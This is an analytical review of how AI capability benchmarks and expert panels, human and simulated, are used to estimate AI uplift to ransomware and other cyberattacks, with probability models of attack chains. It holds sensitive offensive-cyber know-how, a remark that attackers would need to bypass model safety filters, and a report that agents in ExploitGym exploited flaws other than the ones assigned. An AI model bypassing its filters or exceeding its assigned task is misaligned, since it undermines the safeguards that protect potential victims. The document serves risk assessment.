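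*BountyBench* (2025) draws its vulnerabilities from 25 real software systems. SaferAI's team used only one of its three task types, Detect, in which the model has to find a flaw, because it was the hardest and the most relevant to their scenarios. BountyBench has no equivalent of first solve times, and bounty size turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. So the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring each one, by estimating how long a human would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each position, and had a cybersecurity expert check part of the result.

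Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best Detect result available to the team came from OpenAI's Codex agent running the o3 model, which found 5 of the 40 flaws, or 12.5%. In SaferAI's ranking from easiest to hardest, those five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To turn this into a single level, Murray and colleagues added up the positions, which gives 113. They then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

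The human experts had not made estimates for task 14, so the team meant to substitute a slightly easier task that the experts had estimated. The paper's text places the substitute 13th in difficulty, but its own ranking lists it 16th, which would make it harder than task 14. If the ranking is right, the team should have used the much easier task 3 under its own rule.

Cybench scores needed a similar conversion. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it was given, or about 20. The team assumed that these were the 20 easiest, the hardest of which had a first solve time of 45 minutes. The nearest task below that had a first solve time of 43 minutes among those the simulated experts had considered, but only 11 minutes among those the human experts had considered. The two panels' "current AI" estimates therefore assume different capabilities for the same model.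 Claude's actual results also lacked the sharp cut-off in difficulty that the team's assumption implies. It succeeded about 99% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 14% on hard ones.

### Which benchmark goes with which factor

Each factor depends on only one benchmark, because using both would have meant asking experts about every combination of scores. The table shows which benchmark each factor uses in the small-firm ransomware scenario.

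| Factor | Benchmark | The authors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | BountyBench | Tasks involve exploiting applications open to the internet |
| Execution | BountyBench | Tasks use a realistic attacker's environment |
| Privilege Escalation | BountyBench | Some tasks target this directly |
| Lateral Movement | Cybench | A few tasks involve several servers, though neither benchmark fits well |
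| Impact | Cybench | Cryptography puzzles reflect the encryption of files |
| Whether the victim pays | Cybench | Good encryption may strengthen the gang's position |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | The same, though neither benchmark may be informative |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | Encryption affects how hard the data is to recover |
| Number of gangs | BountyBench | Skill at the early steps may decide who attempts an attack |
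| Attempts per gang | BountyBench | Skill at the early steps may decide how often they try |

The first three rows are reasonable. A model that can find real flaws in web software would probably help someone break into a web application.

Using cryptography puzzles to predict ransom negotiations is much harder to defend. Whether a firm pays depends on its backups, its insurance, its policy and how frightened it is, and the gang's ransomware usually encrypts files well enough already. Many of the human experts said they couldn't generalise from the benchmark to this factor, and they had some of their widest disagreements over it. Some thought a model good enough to solve the hard puzzles would also be more persuasive. Others replied that this used to be true, when most of a model's abilities came from general training on text and improved together, but that newer training methods can make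 a model far better at technical work without making it a better writer. That objection applies to any factor where experts have to infer one skill from another.

The simulated experts' most likely values for the chance of payment were 30% at baseline, 34% with the AI of 2025, and 30% with AI that had saturated the benchmark. They evidently thought the benchmark's puzzles had little to do with payment, which seems right.

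These models have no benchmark for social engineering, or tricking people, although two of the nine scenarios start with deceptive emails. The team used Cybench or BountyBench instead, assuming that progress in one kind of skill gives some indication of progress in others. The simulated experts' explanations of why AI would help with invoice fraud cited its ability to write personal emails and research victims. Neither benchmark tests these abilities, so the explanations must have drawn on other information.

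Murray and colleagues acknowledge these problems but reply that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of these factors, so somebody has to use judgement. Uplift studies would be better evidence, but they are expensive, and nobody can recruit a top state hacking unit for a controlled trial. They also cover only existing models, whereas experts can consider hypothetical ones. This is a good argument for asking experts, but a weaker one for showing them cryptography puzzles when the factor concerns extortion, since an expert could estimate it from a description of the model's writing and negotiating skills.

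### Simulated experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than the team could ask of people. For the other eight scenarios, they used simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The prompts had the model consider the skills a benchmark task requires, make a first estimate, check it for over- or underconfidence, and give a final answer. The team used only one round because a second didn't noticeably improve the estimates. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

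Both humans and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

These are the simulated experts' most likely values for the five steps they estimated, next to the baseline:

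| Step | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The changes are small compared with the uncertainty. For Initial Access with the AI of 2025, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 18% and 93%. The most likely value for Execution falls slightly as the AI improves. In some cases the simulated experts gave a lower estimate for a harder task. This should not happen, because the hypothetical model that can do the harder task can also do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts were influenced by how relevant each task looked, or that their judgments of difficulty were more accurate than the ranking.

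*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-wrote the December 2025 study.) The panels' estimates were again close to the human experts' on probabilities but differed on counts. Opus gave higher estimates than the humans of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attempts, at least for the more capable models, while GPT-5.1 gave lower ones.

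When human experts disagree, the choice of model can even determine which of them the simulated experts resemble. In SaferAI's earlier experiments, they resembled the more cautious humans. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot, GPT-5.1 was on average 5 percentage points from the more worried of the two groups, while the groups were nearly 17 points apart. Changing the persona mattered less than changing the model. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points per task, and estimates from one persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panels had seen feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points but the gap between models was still 4.4, so five personas on one model are closer to one opinion than to five.

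Simulated panels did help find a badly worded question. Both panels' estimates of the ransom size were below the baseline. Their written reasoning showed that most panellists had multiplied the average payment by the 30% of victims who pay, although the question was about the payment alone. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

They also had the panels predict AI agents' benchmark scores from the scores of other agents, and the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. This shows that language models can estimate benchmark scores. Nobody knows the true effect of a given score on a gang's chance of success, so for now the models' estimates of that effect can only be compared with those of human experts, who may be wrong.

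### Where the scores stand in late 2026

SaferAI's team chose benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. Cybench stopped meeting that condition within months. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the model solved all of them on every attempt, as Claude Opus 4.6 had. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too uninformative to track its best models.

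BountyBench has the opposite problem, a lack of new results. The published table still covered ten agents when Vaughan (2026), a software developer, reviewed it in June, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page also lists ten, all from 2025. Even then, some agents did much better on the other two task types than on Detect. Stanford AI Lab reported that one group scored 40% to 67.5% on Exploit and 45% to 60% on Patch. The 12.5% on Detect reflects what agents could do in spring 2025, and today's models would very probably score far higher.

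Neither half of the mapping works properly for a current model. In the Cybench half, every leading model gets the "saturated" value. Lateral Movement is 71% for Mythos Preview and would be the same for a model twice as capable, because the experts never considered anything beyond the hardest task. For the BountyBench half, someone would first have to run the benchmark on a current model. Until then, users can choose between the 2025 value, which is surely too low, and the saturation value, which may be too high.

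Other public tests have also become saturated. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that Armadin, a company that tests security with AI agents, had dismissed the public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025. In August 2026, *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, a company that works on AI for security, declared a benchmark with 1,507 real vulnerabilities saturated. It adds that a benchmark can be saturated at a score below 100%, since some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that CTFs in general may be close to saturation, and calls for tests with active defenders.

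Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several companies' new benchmarks, which could replace older ones. One, from the testing lab Irregular, includes privilege escalation and reaching a restricted network. Vals AI tests whether models can trigger and repair flaws in real software, and compares each repair with the maintainers' own. But the experts' estimates are tied to particular tasks, so modellers can't simply substitute a new benchmark. They have to choose and rank new tasks and ask experts all the questions again. Simulated experts could make this much faster, which may be the best reason to use them.

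### Contamination, tools and budgets

A model can also score highly because it has seen the answers. Cybench's puzzles come from public competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions, which may end up in a model's training data. Even a score of 100% doesn't show how much is due to skill rather than this contamination. Contamination is a bigger problem for an attack-chain model than for a leaderboard, because the experts assumed that an AI model able to solve a five-hour puzzle must be good at many other things. If the AI model has only memorised the solution, the resulting step probability is too high.

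Scores also depend on the software around the model, often called a scaffold, which lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of its work. In Cybench's original tests, no model solved a puzzle with a first solve time above 11 minutes without guidance. Murray and colleagues compare this with later tests in which the UK AI Security Institute used its own scaffold. All five models it tested, including three from the original tests, reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. An expert making estimates would treat a move from 11 to 32 minutes as a sign of a more capable model.

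The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that solves a puzzle 30% of the time will pass 66% of the time if it gets three attempts and needs only one success. With 30 attempts, it will almost always pass. The BountyBench results that SaferAI used allowed three attempts, but the experts had to imagine a model that succeeds nine times in ten. Reports of a score don't always make clear how attempts were counted. AI World describes Claude Opus 4.6's result on Cybench as success within 30 attempts, while *Section 3* gives it as the success rate per attempt. How much extra attempts help an attacker depends on the step. A gang can keep trying to build an exploit on its own computers, but 30 failed attempts inside a company's network may well alert the security team.

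Evaluators also decide how long a model may work. In exploit-development tests that Anthropic describes, each model had up to 300 turns, and one version of the test added prompts urging it to continue if it stopped early. A criminal may be more or less patient, and may have less money. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity Challenge Solving on Cybench 33-challenge*, a results page from May 2026, lists two set-ups that each solved 15 of the same 33 puzzles, one at $114 per solved puzzle and the other at $341. The second run cost $5,122 in total, about five times the budget of an OC1 operation on RAND's scale.

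## Which steps hold attackers back, and which of them does AI ease?

A bottleneck is a step that limits how many attacks succeed or how many attackers try, because it is difficult, slow or expensive. Analysts can look for the steps where attempts most often fail or for the steps that take the most time and money, and the two methods can identify different bottlenecks.

In the ransomware baseline, Reconnaissance always succeeds, so it can't be a bottleneck by the first definition. But Murray and colleagues list one of its tasks, going through internet scan results to decide which companies are worth attacking, among the most time-consuming parts of the attack. Initial Access, by contrast, fails in four out of ten attempts, but trying an exploit may take so little effort that the gang can tolerate many failures.

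Low odds mean that fewer attempts succeed, while the time, money and risk involved limit how many attempts attackers make. Murray and colleagues guess that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 working days per attempt. If AI halved the time every part of the job takes, the same ten people could make twice as many attempts even if their odds didn't improve, provided they accepted the extra risk of getting caught.

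### How much one perfect step can add

The probability that an attack chain succeeds is the product of its step probabilities, which limits how much AI can add by improving any one step. If a step succeeds with probability p, AI can multiply the chain's probability by at most 1/p, by making that step certain to succeed.

In the ransomware baseline, the ceiling for a step is the factor by which the whole chain's probability of success would rise if that step were certain to succeed. It is 2.0 for Execution, 1.67 for Initial Access, 1.54 for Lateral Movement and 1.43 for Privilege Escalation. The ceilings multiply together, so an AI model that made all four steps certain would multiply the chain's probability of success by about 7.3. One that made every step certain would raise it from 6.4% to 100%, a factor of about 15.6.

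The estimates for real and hypothetical AI are much lower than this. The simulated experts gave estimates for five steps, which have a combined ceiling of about 9.2. Multiplying the most likely values for these steps gives an increase by a factor of 1.6 for the best AI of October 2025 and 2.1 for AI that has saturated both benchmarks.

The accuracy of each ceiling depends on the baseline estimate. Murray and colleagues' range for Execution runs from 20% to 90%, so the ceiling could be as high as 5 (at 20%) or as low as 1.1 (at 90%). If defences stop far more attacks at this step than the modellers think, AI has far more room to help.

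The least likely event in the scenario is the victim paying, which has a 30% probability. If every victim paid, the gang's income would be 3.3 times as high, but total damage would rise by only 47%, because most of the damage is recovery costs. A step can therefore limit the criminals' income much more than it limits the harm they do.

### Google DeepMind's cost measure

Rodriguez and colleagues define bottlenecks by cost, and argue that the main danger of AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. For instance, finding a zero-day flaw can take an expert months, which has helped limit the most complex attacks to well-funded groups.

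Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. They propose to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. To choose the attacks, they analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, along with Google's records of other incidents. The attempts included using AI to look up published vulnerabilities, make fraudulent emails more persuasive and pick out sensitive documents from a large store of data.

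The basket has seven types of attack:

- phishing, or deceptive messages;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, or flooding a system with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit.

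Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list of bottlenecks from detailed reconstructions of attacks by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the Equifax breach. For each phase of the kill chain, the experts estimated how many days a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI, and the direct expenses, such as hardware. Rodriguez and colleagues valued the work at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

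| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

A phase's share of an attack's cost also limits how much AI can help attackers by easing that phase. If the phase takes a share s of the cost and AI makes it free, the attack costs 1 − s times as much as before, so the same budget pays for 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks. That is 1.56 times as many for Weaponization and 1.24 times as many for Reconnaissance.

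Measuring cost captures savings in preparation, which SaferAI's ransomware chain can't show directly because it fixes the probability of success at 100% for both preparatory steps. Evaluators can also measure some of the cost, for example by timing a model and a person on the same task. But a cheaper attack isn't necessarily more likely to succeed, so a modeller who wants to estimate harm still needs the probabilities.

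The survey's figures are also a poor guide to ordinary crime. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, and states carried out several of them. A salary of $500,000 is far above the $30,000 that Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian professional, and with cheaper labour, hardware and other purchases would be a larger share of the total cost. The averages are also sensitive to single cases. Removing the SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the average cost of the last phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

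After identifying the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues picked the 50 unpublished challenges to test the skills involved. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: 40% of those in operational security (mainly avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages match 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so they rest on very few successes. The model could give only 30 commands per challenge, and it often failed because of simple command errors.

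Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time would mainly help attackers work faster and at a larger scale. In their summary for Google DeepMind's website, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) add that existing tests often overlook evasion and persistence, where AI could be particularly effective. The framework is meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, but the paper reports solve rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings. It gives no figure for how much cheaper Gemini would make any attack.

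The 22% score is now outdated. Google later reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on a much harder outside test, in which models have to carry out attacks from start to finish. The 0% figure appears in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 37% of its runs on the same test.

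### Which tactics get the credit in SaferAI's models

SaferAI's team wanted to know how much of the rise in the chain probability came from each tactic. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Because the steps multiply, the calculation turns out to be simple. A step's gain is its probability with AI divided by its probability without, and its share of the credit is:

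share = ln(gain) ÷ the sum of the absolute values of ln(gain) for all steps

In the small-firm ransomware scenario, for example, the simulated experts' most likely value for Execution rose from 50% to 61% with the AI of October 2025, a factor of 1.22. Execution therefore gets 42% of the credit, followed by Initial Access with 20%, Privilege Escalation with 17%, Lateral Movement with 16% and Impact with 5%. SaferAI's own shares differ because the team used averages instead of most likely values. The shares don't measure the size of the total increase, which in this case is fairly small, a factor of 1.6.

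Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues find that the same five tactics have the most influence, although their summary names only Execution, Impact and Initial Access. The pattern varies a lot between scenarios and partly reflects how they built the models. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the five tactics are the only steps for which they asked for estimates with AI, so the model could not show any influence from the other steps or from the preparation on which Google's experts expected attackers to spend most.

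In some scenarios, Initial Access has a negative share, which would suggest that AI makes breaking in harder. The simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the expert expects no real change. A negative share is therefore weak evidence that AI would hinder attackers.

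The written explanations may be more informative than the shares. For the attack on a major electricity company, the simulated experts consistently said that the AI of 2025 couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to saturate the benchmark probably could. In their view, AI would hardly affect this bottleneck until it passed a certain level of skill, and could then ease it considerably.

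### The jump in exploit development

AI has since become much better at writing exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each vulnerability, an agent was given a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn this into an exploit that ran code without permission. The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as those that hide where a program keeps things in memory. They then switched the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

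| Model | Exploits with defences off | Still working with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws, but not all of them can be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% allow an attacker to run code even with the defences off. Counting only those flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate would be nearer 27%. When the researchers let it work for six hours, it was still producing new exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

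These figures are for models without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. An attacker would need to bypass such filters or use a model without them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

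It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding unknown flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis by the think tank IAPS, treats this as the model's most significant advance, but Epoch AI is more cautious. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise may largely reflect more searching. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

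Epoch AI's reading seems better supported, since no unsaturated public benchmark tests the ability to find flaws in source code, and the counts of recorded flaws don't show how much is due to skill and how much to spending. Epoch AI still credits Mythos Preview with raising fewer false alarms and being better at identifying which flaws matter, both of which save human work.

The cost of an exploit has changed too. Anthropic estimated that a set of Windows privilege-escalation exploits by Mythos cost about $15,700, or some $2,000 each, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Murray and colleagues say an attacker who buys an exploit might pay $10,000 to $50,000. The exploits may not be comparable, but a professional hacker working alone (OC2 on RAND's scale) could afford $2,000. Anthropic expects developing exploits to require significantly less expertise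 as models of this quality become more widely available.

### Do criminals need new exploits?

Better exploits might still make little difference to ordinary crime because, as Axios points out, most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, a post for the security company TrustedSec, Elze (2026) calls Mythos "legitimately impressive" but complains that half the industry has forgotten how organisations actually get compromised.

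Murray and colleagues give several reasons why a ransomware gang can manage without zero-days of its own. Free hacking tools add new exploits quickly. Criminals can often get an exploit on their forums less than a week after an important patch is released, and about 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months after its release. Many gangs also get in without using an exploit. In a Sophos survey, exploited vulnerabilities were the root cause of 29% of ransomware incidents at firms with 100 to 250 employees, and compromised passwords and other credentials were the root cause of 30%.

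This is a good reason not to expect much from AI-discovered zero-days in ordinary crime. It applies less to the skill ExploitGym measures, because its tasks start from known flaws. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Qualys on the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. Over 7,000 had published code showing that an exploit was possible, though the code was usually of low quality. Only 206, less than 1% of all those disclosed, had an exploit ready for use in attacks. An AI model that could turn many more of the 7,000 into reliable exploits would give criminals more ways into companies that patch slowly.

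Even then, the gain for the gang in the ransomware scenario would be limited. Murray and colleagues think it already has plenty of vulnerable companies to attack but not enough time to attack them. Better exploits could still raise its odds at Initial Access, but by no more than the ceiling of 1.67.

This changes when the attacker wants a particular target and that target patches its systems. SaferAI's two scenarios about electricity companies both begin with a flaw the defenders don't know about. An attacker without such a flaw might never start, so if exploits were easier to get, the number of attempts could rise as well as their success rate. Epoch AI expects that if models as capable as Mythos became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

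### Steps that no benchmark covers

Some of a criminal's work, such as laundering the proceeds, has little to do with hacking. ATT&CK has no tactic for laundering, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests it. This gap may not matter much for the ransomware gang, because laundering already costs too little for AI to save it much money. The larger group that supplies its ransomware can handle the laundering, and services that hide the origin of cryptocurrency charge only 1–3%.

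Negotiation looks more like a bottleneck, since it takes time and most victims don't pay. In Murray and colleagues' expert workshop, some participants thought AI could help gangs whose members don't speak English well, or find more damaging documents to use as leverage. Others replied that the police have professional negotiators who would do far better than an AI model. The gang can also hand the negotiation to its supplier.

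Several experts also said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, for instance, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Newcomers could instead work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, but victims are more likely to believe a threat from a group they have heard of. A model's score on hacking puzzles doesn't show whether it can help someone pay a deposit or gain a reputation.

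### Attackers take the easiest route

Attackers can also skip a difficult step. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' data, but now it increasingly just steals it. In the ransomware baseline, skipping encryption would raise the chain probability from 6.4% to 8.0%, the same increase as from an AI model that made encryption certain to succeed. However, the gang would have a weaker threat and would probably get a smaller ransom.

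Criminals can also pay someone else to do the difficult part. One of SaferAI's scenarios is about hackers who steal passwords only to sell them. A gang that is bad at breaking in can buy the passwords from them.

A second way of getting in reduces the most that AI can add. Suppose the gang could also try stolen passwords, and that these worked half the time, independently of the exploit. The gang would then have an 80% chance of getting in by either method. An AI model that made the exploit certain to work would multiply the chain's probability of success by 1.25, instead of 1.67.

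AI can also make one kind of attack more likely to succeed without increasing harm, as long as criminals have a better option. Suppose a second kind of attack costs and pays the same as the first but works only 2% of the time. If AI doubled that rate to 4%, criminals seeking the most profit would stay with the first attack, which works 6.4% of the time. If AI raised it to 10%, they would switch. The second attack would have become five times as likely to succeed, but the criminals' success rate would have risen by only 56%, from 6.4% to 10%. Test scores could climb throughout, but the number of victims would not change until the switch.

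AI agents also look for easier routes. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did this on 90 of its 210 successes. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. In a few cases it decided the first was unusable and went looking for another. Wang and colleagues leave these results out of the main score to compare models on the same flaws, although a criminal would count them as successes.

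## Do success rates on separate steps predict success at a whole attack?

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the right chain probability only if each of them describes the attempts that actually reach that step. For three steps, the exact rule is:

P(all three) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

The rule holds no matter how strongly the steps affect one another, but benchmarks rarely provide the numbers needed to apply it. If a benchmark starts the model fresh on every task, the score for step 3 includes every target in the test, even those where the model would have failed at step 1.

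*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports separate measurements of two steps, finding flaws and exploiting them, for five AI agents and 70 vulnerable web applications. The agents generally found about half of the flaws the researchers had in mind. When the researchers gave them accurate information about the target, the agents exploited up to 90%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a good agent working alone would find and exploit about 45%. The true figure could be higher if the flaws an agent finds by itself are easier to exploit, or lower if its findings are vaguer than the information the researchers supplied. The earlier step can make a large difference. In an older test cited in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had descriptions of them and 7% when it didn't.

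Murray and colleagues ask their experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. This works when success at that step means the earlier steps must have succeeded too. For example, an intruder who has reached a second machine must already have got into the network. It fails when attackers can skip earlier steps. Someone who bought an administrator's password has high-level permissions without having run any malicious code, and may find the next step easier because they look like a member of staff. An expert who has such people in mind will overestimate the chance that a gang that had to break in will succeed at the next step.

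### Soft targets and hard targets

A more serious error is to multiply averages. Suppose a gang's attack has three steps. Half the companies it attacks are poorly defended, so each step works 90% of the time, and the other half are well defended, so each step works 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 21.6% success rate for the whole attack. The true rate is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 37.8%.

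The two differ because the hard companies drop out early. The attempts still going at step 3 are mostly against soft companies, and their odds are better than the average:

| Step | Share of remaining attempts that are against soft companies | Chance of success at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |

Multiplying the last column gives 37.8% again, so multiplication works with the right numbers. The error from multiplying the averages grows quickly with the length of the chain. Over nine steps, the averages give 1%, while the true figure is about 19%.

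Attackers also vary in skill, which would have the same effect as a mixture of targets. But dependence between steps can also make the product of the step success rates too high. If half of companies have strong outer defences and weak inner ones, so that attackers succeed 30% of the time at the first step and 90% at the second, and the other half are the reverse, each step still averages 60%. Multiplying the averages gives 36%, but only 27% of attacks would succeed at both steps.

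The ransomware baseline of 6.4% probably contains some of this error. Each step probability is supposed to cover only attempts that reached that step, but some of the evidence describes all companies. The estimate for Execution draws on the share of companies that use advanced detection software, and the one for Lateral Movement on the share of British businesses with a backup cut off from the network. Companies without the detection software are probably more likely than most to lack such a backup. If all nine uncertain step probabilities were averages over all companies, the chain probability could be anywhere from zero to 50%, the probability of the least likely step. SaferAI's simulation keeps each expert's answers together, but it doesn't represent differences between companies.

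Averages can also exaggerate what AI adds. Suppose AI raises the odds of success at each step from 90% to 95% against soft companies and from 30% to 60% against hard ones. The average success rate per step rises from 60% to 77.5%, so multiplying the averages for three steps gives 21.6% without AI and 46.5% with it, more than double. The true probability of completing all three steps rises from 37.8% to 53.7%, a factor of 1.4. In this example, multiplying averages underestimates the baseline and overestimates the uplift.

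### Retries and getting caught

Attackers can often retry a failed step. If each try works 10% of the time, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose that every failure carries a 20% chance that defenders catch the attacker and stop the attack. After each try there is a 10% chance that the attack has succeeded and a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) that it has failed unnoticed and can go on. The chance of success within ten tries is:

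0.1 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … + 0.72⁹) = about 34%

Unlimited tries would raise the 34% only to 36%. An AI agent that can keep trying all night therefore helps an attacker a lot if nobody is watching, but not much otherwise. Stealth also becomes valuable. Halving the risk of getting caught would raise the 34% to 46%, while doubling the success rate of each try to 20% would raise it to 55%.

The 65% also depends on the tries being independent. If "10%" means that one network in ten has a certain flaw, ten tries at the same network still have only a 10% chance of producing a success. Ten tries at ten different networks would have a 65% chance of finding a vulnerable one.

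The risk of getting caught also varies between targets. In 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA sent its red team, hackers who attack an organisation with its permission, against two operators of critical infrastructure at the same time. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the team reached deep control of both networks, but only one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion. Its staff took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the other, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. If half of targets never noticed a failed try and the other half caught 40% of failed tries, the average risk of getting caught would still be 20%, but the attacker's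 chance of success within ten tries would be 43% instead of 34%.

### Half-finished attacks, repeated tactics and planning

In a chain model, an attempt that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first. In practice, an unfinished attack can still benefit the attackers, who may have stolen files they can sell or left a way in for somebody else. RAND observed one AI model building on another model's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. A failed attempt can therefore improve the odds of the next one if the victim hasn't cleaned up properly.

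Repeated tactics cause a different problem. The ransomware baseline gives Lateral Movement a single probability of 65%, however many machines the gang has to pass through. If the gang has to make three independent moves, each must work about 87% of the time for it to succeed 65% of the time overall. If a modeller instead took the 65% from a test of one move, the true probability for an attack that needs three might be 27%. It might still be 65% if the password that opened the first machine opens the others.

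A whole attack also requires combining the steps. *CyScenarioBench*, from the testing lab Irregular, distinguishes single tasks, paths of several steps, and full campaigns with more than one route. Irregular says that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches, or recover from their own errors. For example, a model moving through a network has to keep track of which password opens which machine, and decide whether to move on or gain more control where it is. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But its argument seems to imply that they overestimate it, since a model that can do each task but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores suggest.

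Irregular later worked with OpenAI to test two OpenAI models both ways. The first three rows of the table show average success rates on separate tasks, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last row shows the average on ten long scenarios.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
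| *Product of the three* | *41%* | *52%* |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

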